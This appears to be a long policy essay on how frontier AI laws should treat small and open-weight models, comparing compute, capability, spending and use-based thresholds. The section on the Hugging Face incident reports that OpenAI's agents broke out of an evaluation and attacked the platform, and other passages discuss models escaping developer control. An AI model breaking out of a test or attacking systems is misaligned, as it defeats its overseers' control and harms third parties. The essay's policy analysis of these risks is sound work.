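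In October 2026, Sacks attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic then promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

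Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, putting leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That looks too high for at least one leading company, Anthropic, which says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, or less than ten times the threshold.

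Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley depends partly on what it costs to reach 10^25 operations. About 2,500 A100 chips running at 40% of top speed would need a year. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $44 million, more than most start-ups could spend on a single model. Newer chips can do the work for less, though. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost $11 million four years later, so the word "eventually" matters in his prediction.

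Most start-ups pay for access to someone else's model or fine-tune an open-weight one instead of training their own from scratch. The risk for them comes from laws like SB 53, which count the compute from the original training run toward a fine-tuned model's total. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a start-up that fine-tuned a leading Chinese open-weight model could have a frontier model, although it's unclear whether it would have a frontier developer's duties.

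An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with this problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the final text, which had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of covered models. To meet that test, the fine-tuning itself had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A similar clause would answer much of Sacks's objection without raising the threshold for new models.

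The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) raised an earlier version of the objection in response to SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* predicts that a 10^26 threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models" than the largest ones, because algorithms are improving and computing is getting cheaper. Only cheaper computing brings more developers over a fixed threshold. The figures for Claude suggest that the prediction hasn't come true so far at 10^26. Sacks has a better case at 10^25, because DeepSeek-V4 is already very close to that threshold.

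### What compliance would cost a small developer

Much of the cost of complying with a frontier law is fixed. A company of twenty people has to do much of the same work on a safety framework as a company of twenty thousand, and Sacks argues that better-funded companies can absorb such costs more easily. EconoTimes gives no dollar figure for these costs, which would depend on the law's duties. If a framework, an audit and legal advice cost $1 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spent $1 billion a year on AI, but 20% of the budget of one that spent $5 million. The smaller developer might well decide not to release its model. Transparency and incident reports alone, which are most of what the state laws require of smaller frontier developers, should cost far less.

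a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* warns that burdens meant for large platforms could leave the AI market more concentrated and give consumers fewer choices. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in the answer. A reply comes from the journalist Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, who points out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but some of the most heavily regulated ones, such as making airliners, have very few companies in them, and concentration is what a16z fears.

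Rules for small models could also waste effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls a high risk in 2023 and 2024 that early AI laws would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main dangers. He was writing about advanced AI in general, but the point applies to small models today. A regulator can't say what a small model's developer should test for if nobody knows how the model could cause a catastrophe.

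The cost argument justifies exempting small developers rather than small models. Meta can easily afford to audit an 8-billion-parameter model, so the only justification for exempting that model would be that it isn't dangerous enough to regulate. A law could also cover small models but exempt small companies, by applying only to developers above a set level of revenue or spending.

Sparing small companies has broad support. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, he adds that tying coverage to research and development spending would save smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that simple rules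 with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

The disagreement is more about which kind of threshold to use. a16z wants revenue thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, because it thinks a threshold should track the risk or benefit that a law addresses. A company's revenue is a poor measure of what its newest model can do.

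### What small and open-weight models offer

Small models are cheap to run. Llama 3.1 8B needs about one fiftieth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Sacks has argued that focused models put pressure on companies selling closed models by offering useful performance with lower prices and faster responses.

Privacy depends on open weights as well as size. A clinic that downloads a model can run it on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. It can't do this with a small closed model that it reaches over the internet. It could in principle do it with a very large open-weight model, but while Llama 3.1 8B can run on a gaming graphics card, DeepSeek-V3 would take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter and so need at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

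Open weights also give users some independence from the supplier, who can't withdraw a copy that users already have or raise its price. Researchers can examine the parameters, change them, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

Duties under frontier AI rules would fall on the developer rather than the clinic, so they would threaten these benefits mainly by discouraging developers from releasing models. Having to write a short transparency report probably wouldn't stop a large company from publishing a small model. But requiring developers to be able to recall a model would effectively ban open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

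### Premises that could expire

Step 3 describes today's models, and distillation or better algorithms could make it false without any change in the law. Step 2 could also be wrong if people using small models for parts of many attacks did enough damage in total.

The argument is also limited to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists loss of control and the automation of AI research among the other risks governments should address. The reasoning about long attacks probably applies to loss of control, since a model that can't complete a long cyberattack would also struggle to evade its developers for long. It applies less well to biological weapons, where help with one difficult step might be enough.

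Defenders of the exemption can reply that lawmakers should adjust the threshold when the facts change. Heim and Koessler recommend updates in either direction, and would raise a threshold if the models above it turned out to pose little risk. LawAI calls updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expects that a law without it will soon stop covering what lawmakers intended. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which wouldn't help if small models became dangerous.

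The reply works best for closed models, because a company can still restrict or withdraw one after the rules change. With open-weight models, regulators would have to act before anyone had shown that a small model could do serious damage.

Compute thresholds are also poorly suited to regulating small models. To cover a model like Llama 3.1 8B, lawmakers would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of about 140, which would bring in every general-purpose model trained with more compute than that one, most of them presumably harmless. A revenue test could exempt small developers, but it would also exempt a small developer whose model was dangerous.

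## The case for lower compute lines and for lines based on capability

Many critics of the 10^26 FLOP threshold think frontier rules cover too little. Some would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and others would replace or supplement it with a capability threshold. The two proposals often have the same supporters, but the reasons for them differ. Lowering the threshold makes sense if compute still tracks capability and lawmakers picked too high a number, while a capability threshold makes more sense if no compute threshold would work well.

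### What Anthropic disclosed

The best evidence that a line of 10^26 operations is too high comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that many took considerably less, and that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

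Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same disclosure on X, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his argument about what it means for regulation. He argues that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that AI is starting to do more of the research that produces them, so models could improve faster even if training runs stopped growing. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

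Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it can't see their figures. A company deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would affect it more than its competitors. But claiming to be more efficient than them is also good publicity, and outsiders can't check the compute figures behind the claim.

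If the figures are right, they are a particular problem for SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers still know too little to write detailed rules. The law can't do this well if many of the models worth learning about are below its threshold.

### Which models the disclosure leaves open

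Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the models it released in 2026, so some, most likely the strongest, may have taken more than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the statement would be true even if Anthropic's top model lines, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably was too, and that several earlier Opus models were below it. These are guesses, and the disclosure made Nesov revise his earlier estimate that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations.

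The statement also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's charts include three, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. Anthropic could have trained all three with more than 10^26 operations without contradicting anything Kaplan or McCandlish wrote.

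So the disclosure shows that the 10^26 threshold misses some models that were at the frontier when they came out, but not that it misses the very best ones. According to backslashN, McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic hasn't got below the threshold simply by leaving that stage out.

backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion, that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be obsolete. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods do the same work with a third as much, in which case matching it would still take 10^26. That is some comfort for compute thresholds in general. It is less comfort for a fixed one, because if methods improved threefold every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would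 take 10^25 in about two years.

### Whether the threshold let the Hugging Face attack through

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform. Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he must have got this explanation from elsewhere, perhaps from California's review of its AI safety laws, published two weeks earlier.

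*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. This could mean either that the agents ran on a model trained with less than 10^26 operations or that the attack wasn't harmful enough. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform normally causes neither.

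Moving the threshold to 10^25 would fix only the first problem, because a law could cover the model and still not require a report about what the model did. AB 1 would address both problems by lowering the threshold and widening the list of incidents that developers must report.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. But that bill also used a compute threshold of 10^26 for newly trained models, so it might have missed the same model.

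### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would apply the lower threshold nationally, according to the post by David Sacks that 24/7 Wall St. quotes. Sacks objected that the bill would reach too many companies. Safety advocates mostly complained that the government could do too little about the models the bill covered.

As Stanciuc describes the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have to be expected to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

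Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. They would have to register but wouldn't need a licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The journalist Shakeel Hashim found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on both licensing and the power to block a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

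The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though not laws on child safety or civil rights. If the bill stopped states from imposing such duties on any model, neither the federal rules nor state rules of this kind would apply to models below 10^25, and a bill with a lower threshold could leave small models with less oversight than before. If it overrode state law only for the models it covered, states could still regulate the rest. Anthropic has conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

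### Hooker's case against compute

All of this assumes that compute is worth measuring. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute predicts risk well enough to justify a fixed threshold at any level. She calls the thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

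She argues mainly that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Developers can remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data, so that a model learns as much from a shorter run. Post-training and inference compute add capability that the size of the pre-training run doesn't reflect. A threshold that suits one year's methods may therefore be far too high for the next year's.

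As evidence, she cites small models that beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

These comparisons are based on model size, but the laws use compute. The Falcon 180B example still holds, because the model trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly five times the figure for Llama 3 8B. BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the figure for Llama 3 8B. It was a big model with little training, so its poor results are better evidence about parameter counts than about compute. None of these small models beat the best large models of their time.

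Hooker's second argument is that researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities a larger model will have. Lawmakers who choose a threshold are in effect making such a forecast, and she found no explanation in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She agrees that scale makes some risks worse. Larger models, for example, memorise more of their training data and so can leak more private information, but this happens far below either threshold.

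Heim and Koessler could accept most of this, because they also call compute a crude proxy and want it only as a first filter. The disagreement is about how crude a filter can be and still be useful. In 2024, Hooker's worry about a threshold set too high was partly hypothetical, because no deployed model had reached 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure two years later supports her, since developers advanced the frontier below that line, largely through the better methods she had described. But it is weaker evidence against a threshold of 10^25, which would presumably have caught many of those models. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

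She would still use compute, but would combine it with several measures of performance in an index of risk and have the threshold move automatically with the models released each year.

### Controlling capabilities rather than models

In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, the security researcher Alfonso De Gregorio (2025) proposes that regulators control specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. They would name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it and set a threshold above which controls on that ability apply. His example is "consistent success in automated exploit generation for critical vulnerabilities", meaning that a model can reliably write working attacks on serious software flaws. A model that didn't reach the threshold would not face those controls, however much compute was used to train it.

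De Gregorio would keep compute thresholds but let test results override them in both directions, because a rigid threshold captures "inefficient or harmless models" and misses efficient dangerous ones. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored over 90% on a test of offensive cyber knowledge from the research organisation MITRE, although its base model, DeepSeek-V3, was trained with well below 10^25 operations.

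The developer of a closed model can refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, or offer hacking tools only to customers whose identity it has checked. Most of these controls disappear when a model's weights are released, and De Gregorio says that users can easily train away any safeguards the developer put into the weights, so control has to come before release. He suggests publishing most of a model while keeping back the parts most useful for attacks, or requiring a licence for them, but admits that this is technically difficult. It may be impossible to separate the parts cleanly, because a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw has most of what it needs to exploit one.

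If the parts can't be separated, controlling the capability means withholding the weights, which restricts the whole model. Even so, the proposal wouldn't affect open-weight models that didn't pass the test, which are presumably the great majority.

Executive Order 14409 already uses a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, but participation is voluntary. A binding version would face some problems that a voluntary scheme can avoid.

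### Finding out only after training

A developer can test a model only after training it, and by then it has spent the money and wants to release the product. The model may also have already done damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

One answer is to test models during training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a regulator could require tests on those copies before the developer gives the model tools or internet access. The regulator could still use compute to decide which training runs need these tests.

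The objection is weaker for small models. If a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $44 million, training an 8-billion-parameter model like Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $3 million at the same prices. Learning after training that the model can't be released would still hurt a start-up, but the loss would be far smaller, and waiting for test results would tie up far less money. It matters more that a small open-weight model is tested before its weights are public.

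### What tests miss

A test gives a lower limit on what a model can do, because the testers may use a poor scaffold or stop too early. On AISI's simulated corporate network, testers with a budget below 30 million tokens would have concluded that every model was incapable. Someone can also fine-tune an open-weight model after the test and give it new skills.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model completes a certain attack 2% of the time. Testers who try it 20 times have a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.98^20), but a criminal can keep trying it on new targets until it works. The testers would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many attempts is affordable for a short task but expensive for an attack that takes millions of tokens each time.

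Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The MITRE test on which DeepSeek-R1 did so well is multiple-choice, and answering questions about an attack is much easier than carrying one out. De Gregorio acknowledges the format's limits but still reads the score as a sign of knowledge that attackers could use.

Regulators can reduce these errors by testing each model with good tools and a large budget, after fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, and by setting the cutoff score below the level that worries them. They can also keep a compute threshold as a backstop, so that a very large model has some duties even if it scores poorly on every test. The tests would still be unreliable, but compute thresholds also misclassify models, and a test result is at least some evidence about the particular model.

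### Choosing which models to test

The hardest practical problem is the number of models. A few companies train models above 10^25 operations, but many thousands of people and companies publish smaller ones. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model, and anyone can make another in an afternoon.

Testing them all would produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 models were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 9 dangerous models and about 200 harmless ones. Somebody would then have to examine each flagged model more closely, and Hooker warned in 2024 that governments had too few technical staff.

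Developers could do the first round of testing themselves. De Gregorio suggests that they label their models with any offensive abilities they find, and that governments reward good practice with tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. This might work for companies with a reputation to protect, but it won't work for the makers of Xanthorox AI, a tool built for cyberattacks that appeared on criminal forums in early 2025.

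Outside evaluators could do more of the assessment, and two recent California laws should help. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mentions both. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Bullock's worry about cheap, undemanding checks would also apply if developers could choose whichever evaluator they liked.

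Regulators could also test a popular base model thoroughly, including after fine-tuning it for attacks, instead of testing each of the thousands of models derived from it. They would still have to decide which base models to start with, and the easiest way to choose is by training compute.

### The distance to small models

Selecting models by training compute would again leave small ones out. Training Llama 3.1 8B used about a fourteenth of the compute in Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on far more text, used only about a sixth. A dense model this small would have to train on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly six times as many as Qwen3 did. The lower threshold would cover more large models, perhaps including some leading open-weight ones, but it wasn't designed for small models.

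In principle, a capability threshold applies to models of any size, but in practice it would cover a small model only if someone tested that model. If regulators tested only models above 10^25 operations, combining the two proposals would exempt small models as completely as the compute threshold does alone.

Lawmakers would need some other reason to test a small model, such as very wide use or evidence that criminals were using it. They could also require a developer that distils a small model from one above the threshold to test the small model for the same dangerous abilities before releasing it. This rule would cover a company that distils its own models, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone who secretly trained a model on another company's outputs.

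## The case for protections that do not depend on classifying models

Some people who think small models are dangerous still doubt that any threshold can deal with them. A compute threshold would have to be so low that it also caught thousands of harmless models, and a capability threshold works only on models that somebody tests. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) gives an early version of this view. It describes a "Big Compute" approach to governance, which assumes that the risky models are closed, well known and trained on clusters of chips that governments can track. Small, hidden and open models don't fit that assumption. It may therefore be better to protect people in ways that work regardless of which model an attacker uses.

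### What criminals could run on ordinary hardware

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *Small models, big threats* (2026) by Prateek Puri of the US research organisation RAND. Puri first measured how quickly open models were shrinking. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. He chose five score levels between 30% and 50%. For each level and date, he took all the models that had beaten that score and noted the size below which the smallest quarter fell.

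For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year, and it also fell at the other four levels. But the tests are ageing, and the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. The study came out in January 2026, but Puri looked up much of his material in May 2025, so the year probably ended around then. He also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests. Training compute may not have fallen as much as size did.

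Puri then estimated how much computation a criminal would need to run four kinds of campaign with models under 30 billion parameters. He based the size of each campaign on real events.

| Campaign | Real events behind it | What the models would produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing aimed at one company's staff | Fraudsters took over $46 million from the networking company Ubiquiti in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails and two images | 15 to 30 days |
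| Disinformation | A network of 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Sexual deepfakes for blackmail | DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | A quarter of US adults in a McAfee survey had met such a scam or knew someone who had | One spoken reply in a live call | 1 to 2 seconds |

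He ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each output took. He then simulated each campaign many times, varying factors such as model size and message length. He raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work a real attacker might give the model, such as researching victims.

By most of the estimates, the work would fit on a single V100 GPU or on an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimates, and someone could buy that many on eBay for thousands of dollars. A rough calculation supports this. A 30-billion-parameter model writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each over 15 days would need about 6 × 10^17 operations, which is about 3% of what a V100 can do in that time at top speed.

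### Why restricting computation wouldn't help

Governments could try to stop such campaigns by restricting access to chips, but businesses and researchers need the chips too. Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary jobs: recognising objects for a self-driving car, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre, screening a company's email for phishing, and training a system that recommends adverts. He concluded that each job takes more computation than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the jobs.

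His own figures don't quite support this. He puts the call centre's transcription at 10^13 to 10^14 operations, while even the smallest version of his disinformation campaign (50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model) would take about 10^16. The phishing filter also takes less than the smallest campaign. Training the recommendation system takes 10^18 or more, which is above the 6 × 10^17 for the largest campaign, at least before Puri's tenfold allowance. But his argument holds as long as the two groups overlap, and they clearly do, so no limit on computation could block the disinformation campaign without also blocking some of the ordinary jobs.

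These figures are also for running models, whereas frontier laws count the compute used to train them. The comparison is therefore most relevant to export controls and limits on renting chips. Training thresholds barely address what people do with a model once it exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts that they are useful for identifying powerful models early, but points out that existing thresholds don't cover inference compute.

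The weakest part of Puri's study is that he assumed small models were good enough to run the campaigns, without running one to see whether anybody fell for it. He cites experiments in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in which people spotted fake faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those experiments tested single messages and images rather than whole campaigns. His phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the email accounts needed for the fraud, and getting that control may be the hardest part.

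The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts also predate modern language models. Small models might make such campaigns cheaper and more common, but criminals could already run them. None of the four cases is a catastrophic cyberattack. Defenders of an exemption for small models can accept all of Puri's findings, because they already concede that small models contribute to fraud and say that ordinary law covers it. So a lot depends on how well ordinary law and the other alternatives to thresholds would work.

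All these protections are hardest to apply to an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home. No company can see what this person types, close their account or take the model back. Removing the original download also helps little. People downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the first download page closed.

### Rules on the developer

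One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, would apply frontier rules to any developer that spends enough on advanced AI research. Its example threshold is more than $1 billion, either spent in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. SB 27, the new California bill to slow AI development, would combine a $1 billion spending test with a compute threshold.

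A company above the threshold would have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between regular reports, it would also have to report big decisions, such as a change likely to make a system much more capable. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was legally a new one. The rules could also cover dangers that aren't properties of any model, such as a spy stealing the company's training methods.

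Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute will get harder to define. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a better way to train models, and its developer uses the discovery to train a much smaller one. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules for the large model also apply to the small one. They would also need a rule for models that keep learning after release. A test based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. A test based on a developer's spending avoids this problem because the developer's duties don't depend on what it finds.

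A rule based on a developer's spending would reach some small or cheaply trained models that a compute threshold misses. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A spending rule would cover o1-mini because it would cover OpenAI. The rule would also cover a system of many small models working together, which could be more dangerous than any of them alone.

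A company could try to evade the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. Their proposal still requires some classification. Only spending on broadly capable AI counts, so somebody has to separate general-purpose research from narrow research.

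The anonymous home user doesn't spend $1 billion a year, so the rule could only affect them through the company that trained their model. If Meta trained it, Meta might have had to look for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. If a small lab or a foreign company that ignores US law trained it, the rule does nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. Strict rules on owning and using such models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such rules would work without close cooperation between countries. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure.

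### Rules on uses

Another option is to regulate what people do with AI. Writing for a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but has no special rules for how companies make hammers. He wants governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and to train prosecutors to handle AI cases.

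The hammer is a good comparison for tools that can do only limited damage. Governments control the sale of explosives because punishing a bomber afterwards isn't enough. Comparing a small model to a hammer therefore works only if the model can't do damage on the scale of a bomb, and people disagree about whether it can.

Rules on uses have an advantage where a known organisation uses AI for a known purpose. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note that the US agencies for medicines, road safety, employment and securities already have relevant powers and expertise. For example, a regulator could set a maximum error rate for an AI system that diagnoses patients, then check whether the system stays below it in practice.

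Such rules can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. Read literally, the bill might have required an employer to write both documents before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. Far more companies use AI than develop it, so a badly drafted rule on uses could cost the economy more than a frontier law would.

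A home user who commits fraud is already breaking the law. A new rule would help where the law has gaps, and legislators have been filling some of them. For example, nearly every US state now has a law against sexual deepfakes of people who haven't consented. But a person who ignores the law on fraud will probably ignore a law on AI fraud too, unless the police can find them.

### Finding offenders and cutting off what they need

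Curl and Rozenshtein explain why ordinary enforcement is difficult. It needs an identifiable defendant whom a court can make pay or send to prison. Someone who hides their identity or lives in an uncooperative country may never face a court. Punishment also comes after the harm, and a court can't make people forget a fake sexual image.

It may be easier to act against the services that an offender depends on. Someone can generate 65,000 posts at home, but needs thousands of social media accounts for people to see them. A voice-cloning fraudster needs a way to reach victims and receive their money. Curl and Rozenshtein call platforms such as online marketplaces and social networks the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. Marketplaces could verify who is buying dangerous chemicals and report suspicious orders, as banks do with suspicious payments. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law,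 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent once somebody notifies them.

These measures work without anyone knowing which model made the content, and often without knowing who ran it. But they will produce errors. A company that screened a billion transactions and got 0.1% wrong would make a million mistakes. Offenders can also move to less regulated services. Disinformation is especially hard to deal with in the US, because the Constitution strongly protects political speech, even when it is misleading. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, partly because the laws could have discouraged parody and satire.

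There is an economic argument for focusing on what attackers need besides a model. After one developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people can afford it and regulators have more people to watch. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models this process and concludes that controls on access mainly delay it. He would use the delay to protect the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. A bioweapon, for example, still requires materials and laboratory work. A hacker needs little besides a computer and a software flaw, so defenders have to fix the flaws instead.

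### Repairing software faster

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, write a patch and get everyone who uses the software to install the patch. AI can speed up the first two steps. The think tank R Street argues that as many defenders as possible should therefore have the best models. It objects to how Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic wanted organisations to be able to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar, so it gave Mythos to about 50 of them in April 2026 and later expanded access to about 200. Banks and hospitals outside that group had to wait for access.

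R Street thinks the wait achieved little, because open-weight models can do similar work. The security start-up Aisle tested eight of them on code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. But Aisle had given them the relevant code, and finding a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one nobody knows about. R Street also cites CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. An early version of Mythos scored 83.1%, and Opus 4.6, which was already public, scored 66.6%. R Street sees this as a sign that the public model was also highly capable, but Mythos failed about half as often, so withholding it may have delayed some attacks.

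R Street's argument is against restricting who can use a model, which most frontier laws don't do. A developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents and still sell its model to any bank. The argument is stronger against rules that would delay or block a release.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also favour defence, their main answer to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with older programs that search for software flaws automatically. Those programs were already far faster than any human, and anyone could download them, including criminals. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that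 restricting models depends on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train them.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to be painless. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies have weak defences, and better tools won't help an organisation that has nobody to install the fixes. They want governments to pay for security testing at such places and to reward experts who report flaws in their systems. That would take legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can put pressure on an AI company. They think this helps explain why governments have spent so little on defence.

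Repairing flaws is the most reliable of these options against an anonymous home user who is trying to hack something, because a repaired flaw is closed to everyone, whatever model they use. Repairs don't help someone who gets a call from a cloned voice. A company can protect itself from that kind of fraud by requiring staff to call back on a known number before sending money, but many families won't have a similar rule. Puri discusses building filters and hidden watermarks into the models, but someone running a model at home can usually disable them.

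### What defenders still need to know

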